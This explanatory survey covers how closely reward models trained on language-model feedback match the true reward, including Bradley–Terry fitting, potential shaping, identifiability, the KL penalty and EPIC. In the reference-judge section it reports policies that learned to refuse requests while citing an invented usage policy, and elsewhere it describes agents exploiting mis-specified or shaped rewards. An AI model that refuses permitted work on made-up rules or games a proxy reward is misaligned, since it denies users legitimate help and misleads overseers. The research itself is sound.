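# How closely reward models trained on language-model feedback match the true reward

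## What does it mean for a learned reward to match the true one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. It helped produce the Go program AlphaGo and is now a standard step in turning a raw language model into an assistant that follows instructions. Outside games and benchmarks, supplying the reward is often the hard part. One common approach is to have a language model judge examples of behaviour, then train a second model, the reward model, to turn such judgments into numbers. The agent can learn to collect this reward even if it doesn't match the one the designers had in mind.

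### States, actions and rewards

In a simple example, a robot carries coffee across a room divided into squares. The state at any moment is which square the robot occupies and whether it still has the cup. When the robot takes an action, such as a step to the left, the room changes to a new state, perhaps partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to each of these transitions. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions; formally, it assigns a probability to every action in every state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run through the room.

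The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If the robot receives a reward of −1 for each of its first three steps and 10 for the fourth, which delivers the cup, the return without discounting is 7. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. An optimal policy has the highest expected return of any policy.

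Language models can be described in the same terms. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the language model is the policy. In the usual set-up, the model receives a single reward when the response is complete.

For some tasks, an engineer can write the reward by hand. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated walking robot, whose reward adds terms for survival and forward movement and subtracts a penalty for effort. Rewards for household chores are harder to write. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a reward for scrambling an egg would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and that a rough formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

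### From human comparisons to AI feedback

Christiano and colleagues' remedy was to show contractors two short video clips of an agent and ask which was better. A neural network learned a reward from the answers while the agent trained on that reward. Knox and Stone had trained agents from human ratings in 2009, and by 2012 Akrour, Wilson and others were learning from comparisons, on small problems with hand-picked features. The 2017 work scaled this up. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks, and 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no programmed reward existed.

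Five years later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used a language model instead of people to label responses for harmlessness. They gave the model a prompt, two responses and a written principle, and asked it a multiple-choice question about which response fitted the principle better. Its answers became the training labels. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, so the reward model learned from a mixture of human and model labels.

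Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two sources of labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback). They ran the same training once on human labels and once on labels from Google's PaLM 2. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 73% of the time with human labels and 71% with AI labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) applied AI feedback to control in *Motif*. Llama 2 compared text messages from the dungeon game NetHack, and an agent learned to play using a reward derived from those comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces how AI feedback has since grown beyond pairwise labels to rewards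 based on written rubrics.

### Where error gets in

All this work follows the same steps. Someone intends a certain reward, called the ground-truth reward. A language model, called the labeller, judges examples using a description of that intention. A reward model is trained to fit the judgments, and a policy is trained on the reward model. Part of the original intention can be lost from each step to the next.

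Some information about the true reward can be lost before any labelling. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, start from a reward written in code and must put it into words before a labeller can use it. In one version, a language model reads the code and describes it in detail. In the other, a language model fills in a template from a summary, to imitate what a careful human stakeholder might write. Where the description leaves something out, the labeller has to guess. The labeller may also see only part of the behaviour. In *Motif*, it sees the game's messages but no picture of the dungeon, and messages appear on only 10 to 20% of screens.

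The labeller also makes its own mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that the order of two responses can affect which one it prefers, most strongly with small models, so they asked about every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the answers. Even then, the largest labeller agreed with human choices on summaries 78.0% of the time and the smallest 62.7%, where chance would give 50%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI feedback statistically as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that a model does, so the outcome depends on how close the two are and how the bias carries into later training.

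Fitting a reward model to the labels adds error even if every label is right. The reward model of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues is a weighted sum of a few features, so if those features leave out hospital capacity in a pandemic task, no choice of weights can account for it. The fit also depends on which behaviour the labels cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training on the video game Pong, the network captured only part of the true reward. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem in language models, where the reward model goes "stale" as the policy drifts away from the responses that the labeller judged. They also tried having the language model score each response directly during training, with no reward model. Annotators preferred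 the resulting summaries in 60% of comparisons with those from an otherwise identical set-up that used a reward model. This suggests that fitting a reward model makes the summaries worse, though the experiment cannot separate the effect of fitting error from that of staleness.

The last step is to train a policy on the reward model. The learning algorithm may fail to find behaviour that the reward model rates highly, or it may find behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates highly. Engineers also often alter the reward before the policy trains on it. In *Motif*, Klissarov and colleagues set rewards below a threshold to zero and shrink the reward for a message each time it recurs in an episode, so the agent never trains on the raw output of the reward model.

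Fidelity here means how closely the reward model matches the ground-truth reward, ignoring differences that cannot affect behaviour. It is a property of the first three handovers, but most experimenters look for evidence of it in the fourth.

### What a label looks like

Most labels are comparisons in which the labeller gets two items and picks the better one or declares a tie. The items may be video clips, complete responses, single game messages or, in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' work, imaginary trajectories for which the labeller sees only the feature totals.

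To get numbers out of comparisons one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which is close kin to the Elo ratings of chess players. If the two items have scores s₁ and s₂, then

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

For a clip, the score is the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives to its steps. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the cross-entropy loss, added up over all labelled pairs:

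loss = −[μ · ln P(1 preferred to 2) + (1 − μ) · ln P(2 preferred to 1)]

Here μ is 1 if the labeller chose the first item, 0 if it chose the second and ½ for a tie.

Suppose the reward model gives the steps of clip 1 the rewards 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and those of clip 2 the rewards 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The totals are 2 and 1, so the predicted probability that clip 1 wins is 1/(1 + e^−1), or 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose clip 1 and 1.31 if it chose clip 2. In the second case, training pushes the totals towards the opposite order. Labels can also be probabilities. Lee and colleagues use the probabilities the labeller assigns to the two possible answers, which might be 0.6 and 0.4. The loss is then lowest when the predicted probability is also 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 between the scores.

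The formula depends only on the gap between the two clips' total rewards, so adding 100 to both totals changes nothing, and one comparison cannot settle which step of a clip earned the credit. The size of the gap is inferred from how inconsistent the labeller is. If the labeller picks clip 1 in 73 cases out of 100, the fitted gap is near 1, but if it picks clip 1 every time, the gap grows without limit unless something else in the training restrains it.

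The Bradley–Terry model treats choices as partly random, which is an odd assumption for labels from a language model, whose answers may hardly vary from one query to the next. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the model's assumptions were made for human choice. For language-model labels, they drop the probabilities and search for weights that reproduce the stated orderings. Christiano and colleagues kept the formula but assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The chance of someone choosing the worse option is therefore always at least 5%, however large the difference in reward, so one mistaken label on an easy pair distorts the learned reward less.

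Instead of comparing responses, a language model can score them. In their version without a reward model, Lee and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10 and weighted each possible rating by its probability, so probabilities of 0.5 for a 7, 0.3 for an 8 and 0.2 for a 9 would give a score of 7.7. Scores are easier to use during policy training because nobody has to pair up the responses, but using them assumes that a 7 means the same thing from one item to the next. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. For language models, how well scoring works depends on the task. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) found direct scores nearly as good as comparisons on short web tasks but far worse on NetHack.

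A label can also apply to a single state or step. In mathematical reasoning, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels on a whole solution from labels on each step. Step labels can catch a right answer reached by bad reasoning, but they cost more to collect. In control tasks, a labeller asked to rate one state will naturally rate how promising it is, which is not the same as its reward. Suppose these ratings are used as rewards. If standing beside the exit is rated 0.9, and leaving gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, an agent that idles beside the exit for twenty steps collects 18. One way to avoid this is to treat the score as a potential and reward only changes in it, as *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) does with scores between 0 and 1.

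### Four stand-ins for the truth

To measure fidelity an experimenter needs a ground truth, and the literature uses four quite different things under that name.

A programmed reward is the most convenient kind of true reward, since the experimenter can evaluate it on any trajectory. It also lets the experimenter separate labelling errors from fitting errors. Christiano and colleagues ran some experiments with a synthetic labeller that always favours the clip with the higher programmed reward, so the only remaining error comes from fitting. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use two programmed rewards in each of three simulators, for pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. One of the pandemic rewards favours strict, steady lockdowns even when infections are low. Few people would want that, so a labeller that ignores its instructions and falls back on common sense should get it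 wrong. A programmed reward cannot establish that anybody wants what it rewards. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques from the standard robotics rewards because a human viewer cannot see torques.

In a second design, common in robotics, researchers fix the true reward in advance and real people try to convey it. Twelve participants in the study for *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) saw the robot's current path next to a path optimised for the true reward, and typed corrections in their own words. Participants in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) saw three trajectories chosen under the true reward and then answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks. These studies include the vagueness of human feedback and still have a known reward to score against. But they test how well people convey a preference they were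 given, so a failure may mean only that a participant misunderstood it. What participants are told can also differ widely from the true reward. The instructions in *CRED* (2026) said that routes over grass may be less energy efficient, which conveys a direction far better than a number, while the true reward gave distance on grass a weight of −2.0 and distance on asphalt −5.0.

Human judgment uses no fixed target. For *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), people watched videos of agents and rated on a five-point scale how well the behaviour fitted a written specification. Of the four, this is the closest to what designers usually care about, but it is noisy. On the summaries that Lee and colleagues used, two people agree with each other only 73 to 77% of the time, so the 78% agreement of their best labeller may be close to the highest the data can show. They had also kept only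 the pairs on which the human annotator was confident, which raises the figure. Ratings also depend on the instructions. Bai and colleagues told their evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, and as a result saw smaller differences in harmlessness between the models trained on human feedback. People also usually judge the labels or the finished behaviour rather than the reward function itself.

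The fourth stand-in is a reference judge, a strong language model whose verdicts are treated as true. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rate responses from 0 to 9 and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then trained policies on the smaller models and had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies. Because the same model supplied the original ratings and the final grades, they could see exactly when the smaller judges diverged from it. Under some of those judges, the training reward kept rising while the reference score fell. This design cannot detect faults in the reference judge itself. Some of the policies it scored highest had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented usage policy and declare the refusal appropriate.

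### Why a successful policy proves little

The obvious way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and measure the policy's return under the true reward, but a wrong reward can pass this test. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. An agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A, so its true return is perfect. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state, even though it could still reach B.

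The learned reward already ranked one pair in three the wrong way round before the road closed. The test did not detect this because an optimal agent visits only the top of the ranking. A fall in return would have been ambiguous too because, as Gleave and colleagues also observe, a faithful reward fails the test whenever the learning algorithm fails to optimise it.

An agent trained on a learned reward can earn more true reward than one trained on the true reward itself, so return is an imperfect measure of fidelity. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the robotics agents of Christiano and colleagues did slightly better on the true reward than agents trained on it directly. The agent in *Motif*, trained without ever seeing the NetHack score, outscored one trained to maximise it. No learned reward can be more faithful to the true reward than the true reward itself. The learned rewards were probably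 easier to learn from because they rewarded useful steps along the way, and return measures this ease together with fidelity.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid the problem by not training a policy on the learned reward. Instead, they measure how closely the learned and true rewards agree in ranking 500 trajectories, both good and bad. This test would reveal the swap of B and C if both appeared in the sample. However, the trajectories come from successive stages of training on the true reward, so they may not include behaviour that only the learned reward would encourage. Any direct comparison of reward functions must also account for policy invariance, which means that two functions can differ in every state and still have exactly the same optimal policies.

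## When do two reward functions ask for the same behaviour?

Multiplying every reward by 2 doubles the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. But adding the same number to every reward can change which policy is best. Suppose the coffee robot gets −1 for each step and 10 for delivering the cup. Adding 2 to every reward turns the step penalty into a bonus of 1, so without discounting, the robot gets more total reward the longer it takes to deliver the cup. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring why people choose their routes and activities, notes that adding a constant is harmless only if the episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

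### Potential shaping

Engineers ran into this problem when they tried to speed up learning with small bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that has to pass through four positions to reach a goal. Each move between positions, forwards or backwards, gives a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal gives 100. If every forward move between positions also earns a bonus of 3, then going forward and back gives 2 − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can collect this forever without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this happen in 1998 in a more complicated bicycle simulation. Their agent earned a bonus for heading towards the goal and received no penalty for heading back, so it kept circling near its starting point.

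The bonus does no harm if the agent loses it when it moves backward. Klassen assigns the four positions the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. A forward move still gives 2, but a backward move now gives −4, so a round trip totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. If the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, the shaped reward is

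R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that R′ and R have the same optimal policies, whatever the environment's transition probabilities.

To prove it, follow one trajectory through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The return discounts later rewards, so the shaping terms of the first three steps add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

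Each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum collapses like a telescope. After N steps, all that remains is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the trajectory never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero, which leaves

return under R′ = return under R − Φ(s₀)

Potential shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states, because the agent does not choose where it starts. The order of the policies and the gaps between them therefore stay the same. For example, a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best under the shaped reward R′ also falls 0.1 short under the original reward R. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the converse that two rewards differ by potential shaping if their returns differ by a constant on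 all trajectories from a given state.

Klassen's slides prove the theorem another way, using the value of each action, meaning the expected return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. If Φ(s) equals the best return obtainable from s, the optimal value of every state becomes zero after shaping, and the agent can find the best action by looking only one step ahead. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning algorithms, shaping leads to the same updates as starting from different initial guesses of the action values. Two rewards can therefore have the same optimal behaviour but differ in how fast an agent learns it. This is one way an agent trained on a learned reward can overtake an agent trained on the true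 one.

Ng and colleagues also proved that positive scaling and potential shaping are the only changes to a reward function guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further knowledge of the environment.

### Where an episode stops

Most training episodes end, and then the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows with two goals how this can change the agent's choice. Reaching goal 1 gives a reward of 0 and reaching goal 2 gives 100, so the agent should go to goal 2. If goal 1 has a potential of 1,000, goal 2 a potential of 10 and the state before them a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ for goal 1 and 100 + 10γ for goal 2. The agent then prefers the wrong goal for any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1. An example is γ = 0.9, where the shaped rewards are 900 for goal 1 and 109 for goal 2.

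Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops, which makes the shaped rewards for the two goals 0 and 100 again. The same applies when a time limit cuts an episode short, because the last state then depends on what the agent did, just as the choice of goal does. A state can keep its usual potential on trajectories that pass through it without stopping. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping term of the last step to zero, but this is not enough, because the potentials of the states just before the goals can then cause the same problem. In Klassen's bicycle example, the goal can have a potential of 9 only because there is no discounting and every episode ends at that goal, so every episode gains the same 9.

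The rule about endings also explains when adding a constant c to every reward is safe. The shift is the same as shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change which behaviour is best. In a task that ends, it can, because the final state must have a potential of zero.

The discount factor in the shaping term must also match the one the agent uses. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that shaping built for one discount factor can change the optimal policy under another, as long as the agent's actions affect which state it reaches next. If an engineer shapes with a discount factor of 1 and the agent trains with 0.9, each arrival in a state of potential 10 adds a net bonus of (1 − 0.9) × 10 = 1, which gives the agent a reason to keep returning to that state.

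### The complete list for a known environment

When the environment is known, the rewards for an action's possible next states can also be changed without affecting which behaviour is best, as long as their average, weighted by probability, stays the same. Suppose that an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and that the reward is 10 in one case and 0 in the other. Changing these to 4 and 6 leaves the average at 5, so no policy's expected return changes. Researchers call this redistribution over successor states. It also covers transitions that can never happen, which may have any reward.

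Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution. This result applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, all of them reachable.

The proof computes a policy's expected return by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The first list is the policy's visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The second is the average reward of each action in each state. Redistribution changes neither list. Since the expected return is linear in the visit counts, two rewards can rank all policies the same way only if the returns under one are a positive multiple of the returns under the other, plus a constant. Scaling the reward produces the multiple, and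 shaping it adds the constant.

In an environment with four states and two actions, potential shaping is the only way to change the average rewards while leaving all expected returns exactly as they were. An agent can only leave a state as often as it enters it or starts there, which limits how visit counts can vary between policies. The returns of all possible policies together therefore fix only five independent combinations of the eight average rewards, leaving three degrees of freedom. Potential shaping accounts for all three, because it has four potentials and loses one degree of freedom by requiring their average at the start to be zero.

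Agreement on the order of all policies is a stricter standard than agreement on the best one. The learned reward in Gleave and colleagues' three-state example meets only the weaker standard, since it ranks the best state first but swaps the other two. Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies and still differ by any amount in how much worse the other actions are. A faithful reward model needs to meet the stricter standard because learning algorithms often stop short of the optimum, and their designers then depend on the ranking of imperfect policies.

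Ordinary distance between reward functions is a poor guide to whether they are equivalent. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward and a huge positive multiple of it are far apart but equivalent. A reward scaled close to zero is almost identical numerically to its own negative, but the two rank policies in opposite orders. Distances such as EPIC and STARC therefore remove harmless differences before comparing rewards.

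### Two rewards that look different

A small example uses all three changes at once. The coffee robot can cross a carpet or some tiles to reach the desk, or give up at the start. On the carpet it spills some coffee half the time, whatever it does. The discount factor is 0.9. The table shows the reward for each move under a plain reward and a disguised version of it.

| Move | Plain reward | Disguised reward |
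|---|---|---|
| Start to carpet | 0 | −20 |
| Carpet to desk, cup full | 12 | 30 |
| Carpet to desk, coffee spilled | 8 | 50 |
| Start to tiles | 2 | 20 |
| Tiles to desk | 5 | −10 |
| Give up at the start | 4 | 6 |

The disguised reward has a heavy penalty for stepping on the carpet and a higher reward for a spilled cup than for a full one, but the same behaviour is best under both rewards. Under the plain reward, the carpet route has an expected return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the tiles have 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, and giving up has 4. Under the disguised reward, the carpet route has −20 + 0.9 × 40 = 16, the tiles have 20 − 0.9 × 10 = 11, and giving up has 6. Subtracting 1 from each plain return and doubling the result gives the disguised return, so both rewards put these three routes, and any random mixtures of them, in the same order.

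The disguise applies potentials of 1 at the start, −10 on the carpet, 10 on the tiles and 0 wherever the episode ends, then doubles the reward. For example, stepping onto the carpet gives 2 × (0 + 0.9 × (−10) − 1) = −20. After these changes, the two outcomes of the carpet route average 40, and redistribution sets them to 30 and 50.

The equivalence depends on spills happening by chance. Suppose someone gives the robot a lid, so it never spills. Under the plain reward, the carpet route is now worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and is still the best. Under the disguised reward, it is worth −20 + 0.9 × 30 = 7, less than the 11 for the tiles, so the robot takes the tiles, which are the worse route.

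Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a redistribution that leaves expected reward unchanged in the old environment can give it any value in the new one. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes that potential shaping avoids this problem, because rewards that differ only by shaping remain equivalent when the dynamics change. Redistribution is also impossible if the reward depends only on the state and the action, because the same move then earns the same reward whether the cup ends up full or spilled. A match between a learned reward and the true one may therefore hold only in the environment where it was checked.

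### What comparisons can and cannot determine

If several reward functions lead to the same behaviour, it may not matter which one is learned from the labels. But even infinitely many careful labels can be consistent with reward functions that lead to different behaviour. Statisticians call this partial identifiability. Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions are consistent with each kind of data. The ambiguity is harmless if all of those functions lead to the same result in the intended use.

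| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments the size of every nonzero reward |
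| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, the scale, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |

"Noisy" here means that the labeller makes mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, at a known rate. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, reveals the step's reward. If the labeller picks the step 73% of the time, its reward is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Without comparisons between fragments of different lengths, the reward can't be determined as precisely. If all the fragments have the same length, for instance, adding a constant to every step's reward changes both returns equally and leaves the labeller's choice probabilities the same.

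Potential shaping shifts the returns of all trajectories from a given starting state by the same amount, so comparing whole trajectories cannot detect it unless they start in states with different potentials. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same.

Comparisons without mistakes reveal less, because a labeller that always picks the better option never shows how much better it is. Suppose that in a one-step task, the robot can take a certain reward of 5 or a gamble with equal chances of x and 0. Perfect comparisons of the outcomes can establish that x is more than 5 and that 5 is more than 0. But the gamble is worth 4 on average if x is 8 and 6 if x is 12, so these labels are not enough to determine whether the robot should gamble. A labeller that errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts would wrongly prefer 5 to x about 5% of the time if x is 8, and about 0.1%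 of the time if x is 12. With enough labels, the error rate would therefore show whether the robot should gamble.

A noiseless order narrows down the reward more in some environments than in others. Skalse and colleagues construct an environment with two actions in which taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second once. This tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, so only their scale remains unknown. In another of their examples, one transition has a positive reward and all others have zero reward, and any positive value for that transition fits the data equally well. Limiting the form of the reward can also narrow it down. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, as in the work of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, each comparison rules out some combinations of weights, and enough varied comparisons can determine the weights up to a common scale.

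When a language model's answers hardly vary, its labels are nearly noiseless, so the training procedure largely determines the size of the gaps between fitted rewards. Lee and colleagues used the labeller's answer probabilities as labels. This gives the gaps definite sizes, but they are correct only if the probabilities depend on the true reward as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Another option is to ask the labeller to choose between gambles, such as a guaranteed 5 and an even chance of either of the other two outcomes. Skalse and colleagues use a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern to show that a complete set of preferences over gambles on whole trajectories determines the reward up to shaping, scale and unreachable transitions.

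The favourable results for noisy labels depend on knowing how the noise arises. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each response as having its own noise level. Multiplying all the rewards and noise levels by the same positive number leaves every comparison probability unchanged. To address this, the paper adds a different kind of label, which records whether a single response exceeds each of two fixed quality thresholds.

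When several labellers have unknown reliability, even the sign of the reward can be uncertain. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each labeller a reliability score, which is negative for one who consistently prefers the worse option. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every reliability score fits the labels equally well, so which of the two solutions training reaches depends on where it starts.

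*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a broader result about human comparisons, using a model in which people may attend only partly to the options and lean towards some by default. For any candidate reward, some set of default leanings reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. A 73% preference might therefore reflect a reward gap of 1, or no gap and a habit of picking the longer answer. More comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations. The same algebra applies when the labeller is a language model, and asking about each pair in both orders removes only the habits that depend on order.

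Even when the noise model is right, comparisons give information only about the items they cover. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that training on comparisons can produce a useful policy, but that the learned reward should not be read as a measure of people's welfare without further assumptions.

### Language models and the KL penalty

Language models are usually trained on single responses, each treated as one step, so there are no intermediate states to shape. The labeller compares responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change any of these comparisons, so the data determine the reward only up to a separate constant for each prompt. This is harmless because the model's responses don't affect which prompts it receives. However, a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response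 that scores 1 on another.

If the policy did nothing but maximise the reward, it would always give the highest-scoring response, and any change that kept that response on top would be harmless. In practice, engineers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) writes the objective for a policy π and a starting policy π₀ as

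average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that the new policy gives. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

For a given prompt, the best policy under this objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

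β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The term β ln Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as tilting the starting policy towards responses with high reward.

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change the trained behaviour, because it multiplies every exp(r(y)/β) by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z. Scaling the scores does change the behaviour. Suppose two responses are equally likely before training, their rewards differ by 1, and β is 1. After training, the better response has a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73%. Doubling the reward raises this to 88%, even though it ranks the responses in the same order.

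The starting policy also matters. If the better response starts with a probability of 10%, a reward gap of 1 raises it to only 23%, so the model still usually gives the worse one. With a weak penalty, small gaps have large effects. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 is enough to produce the 73 to 27 split. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow this way during policy training.

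The same applies to control tasks if the objective includes a bonus for randomness in the agent's actions, another common form of regularisation. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping and redistribution do not change the resulting policy, but scaling the reward does.

Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β, so an engineer can correct a uniform scale error by adjusting β. But the scale of a Bradley–Terry reward reflects how consistently the labeller chooses, and the labeller may be far more consistent on some prompts than on others. If so, the reward gaps are too large on some prompts and too small on others, and no single value of β corrects them all.

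## How is the gap between a learned reward and the true one measured?

Suppose a robot makes five runs from the same starting point. The table gives each run's return under the true reward and under a learned one, which swaps the best two runs and the worst two.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Learned return | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The simplest measure of the gap is the average squared difference between the two rows, which is 10.8. Like any ordinary distance between rewards, it can be smaller for the worse reward. Doubling the true returns keeps the runs in the right order but gives 38.6, while returns of 4.9, 4.95, 5, 5.05 and 5.1, which rank the runs backwards, give only 14.1.

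Shaping causes the same problem for the rewards of single steps. One remedy is to search all the rewards equivalent to the learned one for the closest match to the true reward. Gleave and colleagues tried this on a toy problem in which a point moves along a line. Comparing a few handwritten rewards took 31 hours, and the method gave a distance of 0.58 for one pair of equivalent rewards, when the correct distance was 0.

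### EPIC

Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), needs no search. It puts each reward function into a canonical form in which any shaping cancels out, then measures how well the two forms correlate.

The experimenter first picks a distribution over states and a distribution over actions. Let m(s) be the average reward for moving from state s, by a random action, to a random next state, and let M be the average of m(s) over all states. The canonical reward is

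C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

To check that shaping cancels, write Φ̄ for the average potential. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward itself, γΦ̄ − Φ(s) to m(s), and γΦ̄ − Φ̄ to M. The canonical reward therefore changes by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(γΦ̄ − Φ(s′)) − (γΦ̄ − Φ(s)) − γ(γΦ̄ − Φ̄) = 0

For example, suppose a robot moves between a hall with a potential of 0 and a kitchen with a potential of 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is zero everywhere. After shaping, going from the hall to the kitchen gives 9, going back gives −10, staying in the hall gives 0 and staying in the kitchen gives −1. The average reward is 4.5 for moves that start in the hall, −5.5 for moves that start in the kitchen, and −0.5 overall. The canonical reward for going from the hall to the kitchen is 9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0, which matches the true reward.

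For the comparison, EPIC uses the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists of numbers lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one. In the five-run example, the true returns differ from their mean by 5, 3, 0, −3 and −5, and the learned returns differ from theirs by 1, 2, 0, −2 and −1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives 22, so the correlation is 22/√(68 × 10) = 0.84. The Pearson distance turns a correlation ρ into a number between 0 and 1:

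distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance here is 0.28. It is about 0.71 for unrelated lists and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying either list by a positive number does not change the distance. EPIC applies this formula to the canonical rewards of single transitions that the experimenter samples from a coverage distribution.

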